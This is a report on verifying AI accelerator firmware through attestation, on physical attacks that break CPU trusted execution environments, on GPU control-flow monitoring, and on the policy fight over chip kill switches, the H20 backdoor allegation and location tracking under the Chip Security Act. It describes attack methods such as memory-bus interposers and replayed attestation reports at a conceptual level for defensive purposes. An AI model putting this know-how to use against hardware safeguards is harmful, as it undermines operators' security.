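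An accelerator needs attestation as well as a signature check, as Gu, Stephen and colleagues explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). Authentic firmware may contain flaws, or its maker may have revoked it since signing it. Anyone with access to the server can also change a GPU's security settings without altering its firmware, and the signature check would still pass.

Signature checks sometimes fail. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes attackers who replace a device's firmware and disturb its voltage at the moment of the check, so that a bad signature passes. A measurement of the firmware gives the owner another chance to notice the replacement, unless the disturbance also corrupted the measurement.

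### One exchange

Engineers call the device that reports its firmware the attester and the computer that checks the report the verifier. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier picks a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce, and sends it to the accelerator.
2. The accelerator's root of trust signs the nonce and its measurements together, with a private key that never leaves the chip.
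3. The accelerator returns the measurements, the signature and a chain of certificates. Each certificate is a signed statement about who owns a public key.
4. The verifier follows the chain from the accelerator's key up to the maker's root certificate, of which it already has a copy.
5. It asks the maker's revocation service whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid.
6. It checks the signature and confirms that the report contains the nonce it has just sent.
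7. It compares each measurement with its reference value, the measurement that approved firmware should produce.
8. The cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs, gives the accelerator work or withholds it.

The nonce shows that the accelerator produced the report in response to the verifier's current request. Without it, an attacker could record a genuine report, install altered firmware, and send the old report whenever the verifier asked for a new one.

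| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Certificate chain | An impostor signs a report with a key it made itself |
| Revocation | A thief uses a device key that the maker knows someone stole |
| Signature | Someone between the accelerator and the verifier edits the measurements |
| Nonce | An attacker replays an old report |
| Reference values | A genuine accelerator passes while running the wrong code |

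These checks improve security only if their results affect what the accelerator may do. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an article from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM security chip, warns that a verifier has no effect on security if its results go into a log nobody reads. The most useful response to a failed check is probably to withhold the key that decrypts the model weights, since an accelerator without the key can't leak the weights.

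### A common protocol

A rack contains many kinds of device, and a verifier that needed separate software for each would be expensive to maintain. DMTF, an industry group that writes standards for managing computers, therefore publishes the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a common set of requests and replies. NVIDIA (2025) lists the requests that its network devices support:

| SPDM request | What the device returns |
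|---|---|
| GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES, NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | Its protocol version, features and choice of cryptography |
| GET_DIGESTS | Hashes of its certificate chains |
| GET_CERTIFICATE | The certificates themselves |
| CHALLENGE | A signature that covers a nonce, which shows it has the private key |
| GET_MEASUREMENTS | Its measurements, signed with a nonce if the verifier asks for a signature |

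The hashes save time, because a verifier that already has a matching copy of the certificates can skip the download.

The devices on NVIDIA's list sign their reports with the elliptic curve P-384, so the reports have the same long-term weakness as firmware signed that way. Breaking one key would do less damage, though, because each device signs with its own. An attacker who worked out one device's key could forge reports only for that device, unless they also broke a key higher up the certificate chain.

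### Keys that depend on the firmware

If malicious firmware gained control of the part of the chip that signs reports, it could sign a report containing the approved hashes, and the signature would be genuine. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, deals with this by making each signing key depend on the code that uses it.

The factory gives each device a random secret, S₀. When the device starts, its read-only code hashes the first piece of changeable firmware, F₁, and mixes the hash with the secret. Later pieces go through the same step:

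S₁ = HMAC(S₀, H(F₁))

S₂ = HMAC(S₁, H(F₂))

HMAC is a hash that takes a secret as a second input, and nobody knows a practical way to recover its inputs from its output. The read-only code passes S₁ to F₁ and blocks access to S₀ until the next restart. F₁ uses S₁ to make its signing keys, and the same S₁ always produces the same keys.

A toy version replaces HMAC with multiplication, dividing by 101 and keeping the remainder. Suppose S₀ is 7 and the two pieces of firmware have hashes of 4 and 9. Then S₁ is 7 × 4 = 28, and S₂ is 50, the remainder when 28 × 9 = 252 is divided by 101. If someone alters the first piece so that its hash is 5, S₁ becomes 35 and the second piece's secret, S₂, becomes 12, even though the second piece is unchanged.

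The layer that starts the reporting firmware, which signs the accelerator's report, also signs a certificate containing that firmware's public key and hash. Malicious firmware in its place can still sign a report full of approved hashes, but the certificate will contain the malicious firmware's own hash. The verifier catches the mismatch by comparing the hash in the certificate with the one in the report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the results its verifier can return, includes this comparison.

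Layered keys also help after a maker fixes a flaw. If a bug in version 3.0 leaked S₁, a thief could imitate a device running 3.0 for as long as verifiers accepted that version. The thief couldn't imitate the same device running 3.1, because the new hash produces a new secret that can't be computed without S₀. A flaw that leaked S₀ would be far worse, since the maker can't change a secret fixed in the chip at the factory.

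### NVIDIA's accelerators

Gu and colleagues, most of them at IBM, pieced together how attestation works on NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from the Hopper generation that preceded Blackwell. The H100 first runs read-only code, which loads and authenticates the next stage of firmware and measures certain security fuses. The GPU derives its attestation key from these measurements, and a permanent identity key from the factory signs that key's certificate, much as in DICE.

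The GPU supplies two certificates and the driver on the server supplies three more, including NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier discards that root certificate and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a chain that matched it.

The verifier then requests the signed report, which contains 64 measurement records and data identifying the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. It uses this data to download two signed files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. If all the measurements match the reference values, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state and start work.

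NVIDIA says the measurements cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the hardware's state after start-up, some settings that change while the GPU runs, small programs that the driver loads into the GPU, and a block of proprietary data. The verifier also reports whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled. An operator should refuse any GPU with debugging enabled, even if every hash matches, because debug access can expose what the GPU is processing.

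A customer can run the verifier on its own machines or send the report to NVIDIA's remote service, which returns a signed verdict. The remote service takes less work, but NVIDIA collects the customer's IP address and each GPU's unique identity. A customer that doesn't want NVIDIA to know which GPUs it is running, and from where, should run the verifier itself.

NVIDIA describes a similar flow for its Blackwell-generation HGX B200 and B300 systems, which protect up to eight GPUs together. The verifier checks the GPU's report along with measurements from an Intel or AMD processor, and the system releases secrets only if both pass. The GB300 rack has 72 GPUs and NVIDIA's own CPUs, so the same arrangement may not be available there. Before ordering, a buyer should ask NVIDIA which parts of the rack can attest and whether an outside verifier can check them together.

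Even on the H100, outsiders know only part of the process. Gu and colleagues found NVIDIA patents in which one security processor on the GPU writes the report, and a company presentation in which a different one does. They didn't think the difference mattered to users, but it would matter to anyone auditing the code that signs the report.

### AMD and Google

AMD documents attestation most fully for its server CPUs. Those processors sign reports with a key derived from a secret in the chip and the version numbers of its security firmware, so a verifier can tell a patched processor from an unpatched one. AMD doesn't seem to have published as much detail for its Instinct accelerators. A buyer can ask whether a particular Instinct model contains Caliptra and which parts of the firmware its attestation reports cover.

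There is little public detail on how Google attests TPU firmware. Most TPU users rent the chips and depend on Google to check them. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that cloud companies give customers a few results they can check, such as proof that the device comes from a trusted vendor, its serial number and evidence that the machine runs the intended software.

The Trusted Computing Group points out that customers gain some protection when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are different companies, because the two would have to collude to carry out an attack. A TPU customer in Google's cloud doesn't have that protection, because Google designs the chip, operates the data centre and runs the checks. A customer renting NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud can check NVIDIA's certificates independently of Google.

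### A fleet of 10,000

In this invented example, an operator attests 10,000 accelerators overnight. Its policy allows firmware version 3.1 and, for another two weeks, version 3.0. Version 2.8 has a published flaw.

| Reply | Accelerators | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3.1 | 9,200 | Any work, including jobs with model weights |
| Version 3.0 | 640 | Any work until the deadline |
| Version 2.8 | 158 | No weights until updated and attested again |
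| One unknown measurement | 1 | No work while staff investigate |
| No reply | 1 | No work until a technician has looked at it |

The 158 accelerators on version 2.8 passed their own signature checks and started normally. Unless the operator had raised their rollback counters, nothing inside them would have blocked the old version, so the operator finds them through attestation.

If those 158 are replacement parts scattered at random among the 139 racks, about two thirds of the racks contain at least one. A rule that every accelerator in a rack must run current firmware before the rack gets work would therefore stop most of the cluster because of 1.6% of its chips. The operator would do better to update spares on a test bench before installing them.

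Updating everything at once is also risky because some updates can't be undone. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of its Hopper systems that they can't return to version 1.7.1 or earlier after installing version 1.8.0.

#### The unknown measurement

An unknown measurement could be evidence of tampering, but it could also have a harmless cause. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which involves blowing fuses. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and five driver versions didn't recognise the new values. NVIDIA told customers that such a mismatch might come from the repair rather than an attack, and advised them to install a newer driver.

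The operator should first find out which record failed. If it describes the memory configuration and the repair history matches, a driver update will probably resolve the mismatch. If it describes firmware, the operator should keep the accelerator out of service and preserve the contents of its flash memory, because reinstalling the firmware would probably erase both the mismatch and any evidence of its source.

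Frequent false alarms weaken security because staff learn to dismiss them. If one attestation in a thousand failed by accident, a nightly check of 10,000 accelerators would produce ten false alarms, and a single tampered device would be one alarm among eleven. Repeating each failed check removes most failures caused by dropped messages, but a device with a repaired memory channel will fail every time until the operator updates the driver.

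The Trusted Computing Group is also concerned about the cost of false failures. The largest AI computers need almost every component working, so false failures could idle a whole system, and a single bad result could lead an operator to scrap hardware worth millions. Scrapping a machine makes sense only if nearly all failures are real.

#### The accelerator that doesn't reply

An accelerator that doesn't reply to a request for its firmware report most likely has a loose cable or a crashed controller. The scheduler still has to treat no reply as a failure, because otherwise an attacker whose altered firmware can't produce a valid report could get past the check by having the device ignore the request.

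### Who supplies the reference values

NVIDIA makes the GPU, signs the certificate for its key, writes the firmware and publishes the values that the firmware's measurements should match. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, NVIDIA's guide to its network devices, describes the company as both the party that vouches for each device and the provider of its reference values. A successful attestation therefore shows that a device NVIDIA vouches for is running code NVIDIA released. If NVIDIA had released malicious code, the device would still pass.

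NVIDIA generates the reference files during the same builds that produce the driver and VBIOS. If an intruder at the company altered the source code before a build, the reference values would match the altered firmware.

A buyer who uses a different verifier still depends on NVIDIA. Intel offers a service that checks the CPU alongside NVIDIA's verifier for the GPU, but the GPU's reference values still come from NVIDIA. Petrie and Aarne propose that an open, auditable processor monitor the accelerator from outside, possibly in place of the network card or the management controller. Someone would first have to design that processor and fit it to the hardware.

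In the meantime, an operator can keep its own list of allowed measurements and add a release only after testing it. This has much the same benefits and limits as a second signature from the owner. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something real, such as an audit, and that a hash alone means little if a state has compelled a cloud provider to install a compromised build.

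Some measurements also have no published reference value. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* covers only values that stay the same across machines and configurations. For the rest, the operator has to record each machine's values when it arrives and look for later changes. This method will not detect tampering that happened before delivery.

For the highest-security networks, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for no outside connections, so a verifier there can't contact NVIDIA. Staff can bring in copies of the reference files, which NVIDIA has signed. Checking for revocation is harder, because NVIDIA's verifier requires a response containing a fresh nonce, and a stored copy can't contain one. The operator would have to import revocation information on a schedule and accept that it may be a few days old.

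### Parts missing from the report

An accelerator's report covers only the accelerator. The NVIDIA guide to the GB200 switch tray, from the generation before the GB300, lists the parts of the tray that can produce their own reports:

| Part | What its report covers |
|---|---|
| Management controller | Its firmware |
| Programmable logic chip | The configuration loaded into it |
| The tray's CPU | Its start-up firmware |
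| Each NVSwitch chip | Its firmware |
| TPM | The programs that load the operating system, and some start-up settings |

In the first four rows, a security chip takes the measurements and signs them. The measurements cover both flash memories that store the part's firmware, so malicious code in the backup copy would show up too. NVIDIA's ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 network devices can also attest, and the GB300 contains both ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3.

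The tray guide doesn't cover fans, power supplies or the optical transceivers that plug into switches. Small microcontrollers often have no private key and no trusted component to measure their firmware. For these parts, the buyer has to rely on provenance records, a second supplier and, where the maker allows it, reading out the firmware and comparing it.

The management controller collects most of the reports on the switch tray and passes them to the verifier. It can't edit them, because it doesn't have the other parts' signing keys, but it can fail to deliver them. In one of NVIDIA's interfaces, the nonce is optional, and the management controller generates one if the user leaves it out. An altered controller could then use an old nonce and return an old report, so the operator's verifier should always supply its own nonce.

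### Physical attacks on the CPU

Confidential computing protects data while a machine is processing it, even from the machine's administrator. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the processor isolates and encrypts. On NVIDIA's H100, software inside a TEE on the CPU checks the GPU's report to determine whether the GPU can be trusted. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell also relies on the CPU's TEE to verify the code it runs.

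In 2025 researchers demonstrated three inexpensive attacks that let someone with physical access to a server break its TEE. Each used a small device placed between the server's processor and its memory. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory. The WireTap equipment cost about $1,000 and the Battering RAM device less than $50, The Hacker News reported in October. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to current servers with DDR5 memory, again for under $1,000. An earlier estimate for similar equipment was around $170,000.

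All three attacks work because server processors encrypt memory without a random element that changes with each write, so the same data stored at the same place always looks the same when encrypted. An observer can learn which encrypted pattern goes with which value. Chuang and colleagues used this method to extract the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its own reports, from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date.

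An attacker who has a CPU's attestation key can sign a report for any software on any computer. Chuang and colleagues also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own, and ran AI workloads without protection while passing the check. This worked because, with the CPU attestation broken, nothing reliable tied the GPU's report to the machine doing the work. The published work doesn't involve extracting a GPU's signing key.

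A company that owns its accelerators can partly guard against firmware reports that come from the wrong GPU. It can run the verifier on a separate, well-guarded machine and compare each GPU's unique identity with a list of which GPU belongs in each slot. A report from another GPU would then show an unknown identity, or one that appeared twice in the cluster. But someone who controlled the server could still relay the request to the right GPU and run the work elsewhere.

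The chip makers didn't treat the attack as a flaw to fix. AMD announced no planned mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because its protection doesn't cover physical attacks. Intel likewise left its position unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said it can't fix the memory encryption on existing CPUs with an update, so servers now in use will probably remain vulnerable to the attack until they are retired. Software countermeasures exist, but The Hacker News reported that they are likely to be expensive.

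AMD made an exception for a different attack in December 2025, when it released fixes for a flaw in its security processor that could be exploited only with physical access. It did so although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places that attack outside what the protection covers. The difference seems to be that AMD could fix this flaw with new firmware.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that such protections are supposed to defend against physical access. The objection is strong for a customer renting a server, because the server's owner has physical access. A developer that trains in its own building has less reason to worry about the owner, but still has to consider maintenance contractors and its own staff. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, so physical security and ordinary software security both make it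 harder. When the attack became public, there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside a laboratory.

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific CPUs known to be in physically secure places, or checking a machine's location. An owner with its own inventory can list these CPUs more easily than a cloud customer can.

### Code that changes after start-up

Most measurements describe what a device loaded when it started. If an attacker later exploits a flaw to take control of the firmware running in memory, the file in flash stays the same and its hash still matches. For example, an AMI flaw let attackers log in to management controllers without a password and restart servers through genuine firmware. Restarting a device removes code that exists only in its memory, but the attacker can return the same way until the maker fixes the flaw.

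Attestation could also cover the model that an accelerator loads. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, note that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU can take several minutes. Their method moves the hashing to the GPU to make frequent checks practical. On current hardware, this speeds up hashing but doesn't produce a signed hardware report of the result, which will need a future extension to Intel's trusted execution environment (TEE).

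A hash taken when a program loads can't show what the program does afterwards. Attackers can sometimes overflow a program's memory so that it jumps to code it was never meant to run next. That code may all be part of the original program, so the hash stays the same.

Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at NVIDIA, tried to detect this on GPUs in *WarpGuard*. Their system first maps which blocks of code may legitimately follow which in a GPU program. While the program runs, the system records the path taken and sends the record to a verifier, which looks for steps that aren't on the map. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32 that usually follow the same path, so WarpGuard keeps one record per group instead of 32 identical ones.

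To test WarpGuard, the team reproduced a known attack in which an overflow made a GPU program jump to a function that added 10 to a number instead of adding 1. The function was part of the original program, so a check at load time would have missed the attack. WarpGuard detected the attack because the program had no legitimate path from that jump to the function.

WarpGuard also checks which GPU programs the CPU starts, and with what settings, because an attacker could swap one approved program for another. In a robot, for example, an attacker could replace the obstacle detector with a model that rarely detects obstacles. The team only reasoned through this part, and in the prototype a person must compare the launches with the rules by hand.

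The monitoring made programs much slower:

| Test | Recording every block of code | Recording only function calls |
|---|---|---|
| General GPU benchmarks | 2.4 to 128 times slower, 39.3 on average | 1.2 to 113 times slower, 26.7 on average |
| Eight AI models answering queries | 15.5 to 120 times slower | 1.9 to 6.9 times slower |

These figures come from a small NVIDIA board for robots and similar devices, and might be better or worse on a data-centre GPU. But even a 1.9-times slowdown would leave a $500 million cluster doing the work of one worth about $263 million. A developer might accept that for an occasional test job, but probably not for a whole training run. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the monitoring code. On CPUs, built-in tracing hardware keeps the slowdown below 5%, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

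The prototype also isn't designed to defend against an attacker who tampers with firmware. Lindenmeier and colleagues assume that the operating system, GPU driver and hardware are uncompromised, so altered firmware could falsify the records. The records sit in memory that the monitored program can write to, so a hijacked program has a short time to erase its traces before the system sends the records on. Some AI frameworks, including PyTorch, can also generate GPU code while a job is running, and a map made in advance wouldn't include that code.

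Lindenmeier and colleagues want GPU makers to add hardware that can record a program's path or hash it inside the chip. Buyers would have to request this hardware before tapeout.

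## Who controls the hardware after it is sold

An owner who has attested every accelerator in a cluster knows which firmware the accelerators are running but can't replace it with firmware the maker hasn't signed. The maker's next release can fix a flaw, slow down one kind of calculation or remove a feature. If it also raises the rollback counter, the owner can't go back to the earlier release.

In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards, NVIDIA announced that its new RTX 3060 gaming card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The driver, firmware and chip checked one another so that owners couldn't remove the limit. A month later NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit on many cards without any change to the hardware.

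To disable an accelerator in someone else's building, a maker needs both the signing key and a way to get new firmware onto the device, which the owner normally installs. Alternatively, the maker could hide a dormant function in an earlier release and trigger it after installation with a date or a signal. The owner can refuse a bad update, but that does not remove a function already in the chip.

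### Backdoors, remote controls, checks and updates

People often use "backdoor" and "kill switch" for any power a maker keeps over a device after selling it. The differences between these powers matter to a buyer because only some of them can be written into a contract.

| Kind of control | What its holder can do | What the owner knows |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden backdoor | Get into the device or disable it | Nothing |
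| Disclosed remote control | Lock or disable the device | That the control exists, and who holds it |
| Licence or location check | Learn where the device is, or withhold a function until it meets a condition | The condition |
| Ordinary update | Change anything that the firmware controls | What the release notes say, and when the update arrives |

Farm machinery is a good example of disclosed remote control. In 2022 Russian troops took equipment worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya. The machines would not start there because someone had locked them remotely. Most people would approve of that use, but a farmer who had bought a tractor might worry about who else could lock it.

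A location check can only report where a chip is, or it can stop the chip from running outside an approved country. The second kind is a kill switch triggered by location. The maker could turn the first kind into the second with a later signed update, so a buyer who accepts a location check should ask what the maker is allowed to change afterwards.

### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with American export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain what it called backdoor risks in the chip. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reported that the regulator was concerned the H20 could be tracked and turned off remotely. The regulator claimed that American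 AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for doing this was mature.

The regulator told NVIDIA to submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, but could lead to a formal security review. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its chips.

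The allegation combines two claims, that NVIDIA could build remote tracking and shutdown, and that it had put them in the H20. The public evidence supports only the first. *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (Reuters, 2025) had reported in May that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, planned a bill that would have regulators require tracking of exported chips and stop chips without a proper licence from starting up. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts agreed. He acknowledged that blocking start-up would be harder.

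In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably worry about what a future NVIDIA product or update might contain, but a proposal to require a function is, if anything, weak evidence that current chips don't have it.

Chinese state media went further than the regulator. The Sun (Malaysia) reported that Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state television, claimed hardware backdoors could allow "remote shutdown", and that the People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs". By 12 August the authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

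NVIDIA told reporters on the day of the summons that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw beyond the user's control and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". That argument is a good reason not to build one, but it doesn't prove that NVIDIA didn't. The denial also concerns the chips as they are, and a signed update could change what they do.

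The denial cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the NSA promoted in 1993. The government would have kept a copy of each chip's key so that investigators could read messages. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data that led investigators to the right key, because only a 16-bit checksum, with 65,536 possible values, protected it. His method took about 42 minutes on average. Criminals could therefore have used the chip's strong encryption without giving the government access, while honest users would still have risked the theft of their stored keys. Similarly, if smugglers could easily remove a location check, they could escape it while honest buyers still bore its risks.

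#### Evidence that could settle the claim

Failed attempts to demonstrate a hidden command, however many, would not disprove the allegation, although one working demonstration would prove it. If the command needed a secret 128-bit code, someone trying a billion codes a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. An H20 could therefore pass every practical test from outside and still contain the command.

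Part of the claim is easier to test because it concerns remote control. An H20 has no network connection of its own, so an outside signal must reach it through the server, for example through the driver or in the data it processes. Engineers could run H20 servers on an isolated network for several months and record everything the servers try to send. Any attempts to contact NVIDIA would need explaining. If the servers ran normally without outside contact, the chips would not depend on regular permission from outside, although they might still respond to a signal that was not sent during the test.

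The strongest evidence against NVIDIA would be a copy of H20 firmware that contains a disabling function and has a valid NVIDIA signature. NVIDIA could disown the file only by saying that someone had stolen its private key or tampered with its build. No evidence that outsiders could check in this way ever emerged for the allegation against Supermicro.

NVIDIA's best defence would be an outside review of its source code and a reproducible build, both covering the read-only start-up code. Britain tried something similar with Huawei. From 2010 a centre in Banbury, which Huawei paid for and British officials later oversaw, examined the company's source code. By 2019 the centre's overseers had reported serious engineering flaws, which British officials did not attribute to Chinese state interference. The overseers also still could not be generally confident that the reviewed code was the code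 running in British networks. A similar centre for the H20 would take years and could miss a hidden circuit.

The Chinese regulator does not seem to have published a technical finding, and NVIDIA has not published whatever it submitted. The allegation is best treated as unproven for now, although it is correct on the underlying point that NVIDIA could change the chip's behaviour with a signed update.

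### How a location check works

The usual proposal adds a timer to an attestation exchange. A server in a known place measures how long the chip takes to reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and it has to go there and back, so

distance ≤ 100 km × t

where t is the time in milliseconds between the question and the reply. A reply after 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 400 kilometres. A slow reply shows much less, because congestion or a roundabout cable route can also cause it. The chip's own signing time counts too. If signing takes 10 milliseconds and the server can't subtract that delay, the limit grows by 1,000 kilometres.

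Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* describes a case where checking a chip's location by its response time might have helped. Servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips reportedly turned up in Shanghai, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. A chip in southern Malaysia could respond in a few milliseconds.

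A competent smuggler would probably disconnect the chip instead of letting it respond late to a location check. Investigators wouldn't know where the chip had gone, but they would know which customer to visit. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the main benefit of such checks is separating exported chips that very likely haven't been smuggled from those that deserve investigation. A thief who extracted a chip's private key could respond from a computer in Malaysia while the chip ran in Shanghai, but would have to do this for every chip.

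### The Chip Security Act

Foster and the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records that a House committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

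Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the act in the final defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released or passed that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The fullest public guide to the act's contents is the version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. This could be any of several things:

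- regular inspections or stock counts at the customer's site
- regular written confirmation from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- a timed reply to a trusted server, as in the Singapore example
- other mechanisms that Commerce approves

The written confirmations that the act calls "attestations" are a company's statements about its stock, not a chip's signed report of its firmware. An exporter could meet the requirement without changing any firmware if Commerce accepted inspections or company statements.

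Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a control that stops a chip outside an approved area) or physical changes to the hardware. But it does not forbid Commerce from requiring them, and it leaves Commerce's other export powers intact. The text excludes chips in the United States. Two years after enactment, officials would have to study stronger mechanisms, including whether each might introduce new vulnerabilities. Commerce could then require those mechanisms.

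#### Whether the checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Foster said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

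CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, points to working prototypes on NVIDIA's H100. It also argues that developers shouldn't have to prove the technology at global scale before the government requires it, because companies that oppose deployment can prevent that proof. The objection is fair, but a prototype on a few machines with cooperative owners provides little evidence of how a check performs against smugglers.

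The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need about ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The estimate excludes most of what chip makers and their customers might spend, because budget rules don't treat conditions on export licences as mandates.

### NVIDIA's own tracking software

NVIDIA already has software that does much of what the act describes. In December 2025 it announced an optional service, now called Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a small open-source program on each server. The program reads temperatures, errors and settings but can't change them. The service can also estimate which country a chip is in from its attestation data and network delays, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

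On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its software to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA said the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company had not disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply.

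According to NVIDIA, the service's firmware checks work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H20, the chip Beijing was worried about, belongs to the older Hopper generation, so the service can't attest it.

Outsiders also disagree about what NVIDIA can see. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes a TechCrunch report that the software does not provide data directly to NVIDIA and can't identify smuggled stock by itself. The point about smuggled stock makes sense, since a smuggler needn't install the program. The claim about data is harder to reconcile with NVIDIA's technical description, in which the program sends its readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages. A customer who cares about this should record what the program sends and get NVIDIA's permitted uses of the data in writing.

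### The costs of a required control

The objection that a required control gives attackers another target is strongest for a kill switch. If every exported accelerator had one, anyone who stole the key could stop clusters around the world, and the owners could not remove the switch.

A reporting check has a smaller weakness, because intruders who took over the server that times the replies could falsify locations but not stop the chips. The monitoring program still adds code to every machine, though, and intruders who corrupted its updates could run their own code there. Huizenga's text would also let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. A hostile state could use that record to find foreign AI data centres, some of which might be military targets.

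Inspections and written statements add no code to the chips, but they are easier to cheat. They are the only options on the list that suit a high-security cluster with no outside connections, because chips there can't communicate with a remote server.

The H20 dispute is the best evidence that required controls reduce foreign trust, since the Chinese regulator cited the American proposals when it summoned NVIDIA. NVIDIA's sales in China were $17 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13% of its total. NVIDIA now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although Eastland reports that the company made $2.4 billion in the region in the three months to October 2026. Distrust can explain only part of that decline.

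Buyers in countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates are a better test, because they have few alternatives and no comparable domestic industry to protect. Some might prefer a modest check if it got them a licence sooner, and Huizenga's text calls for Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with the mechanisms. The objection would be much stronger if buyers there started choosing Huawei and gave location checks as the reason.

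### What the American government asks for itself

The American government doesn't want outsiders to control the AI it uses either. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Section 2(c) requires the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". They are to do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

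CFR, an American think tank, interprets the passage as requiring "no 'kill switches'" and penalising companies that don't comply with the loss of their contract. Under Section 3(b), agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum binds the government, so it gives an ordinary data-centre owner no rights against NVIDIA.

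How far Section 2(c) applies to accelerators is uncertain because it refers to an "AI system", a term the memorandum doesn't define. The memorandum includes chips, servers and networking in its definition of the "AI technology stack", which it uses when defining AI security. Even if the section covers a cluster's hardware, a contract clause can only forbid a chip maker from issuing a crippling update. The maker would still have the signing key, and therefore some of the ability to issue one. Removing that ability takes technical measures, such as requiring the government's own signature on every update.

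The American position only partly parallels Beijing's complaint about the H20, because Huizenga's text doesn't require anything that could disable a chip abroad. Foster's 2025 idea of stopping unlicensed chips from starting up was closer to what Beijing feared, but the June 2026 text doesn't direct Commerce to adopt it.

### What an owner can do about it

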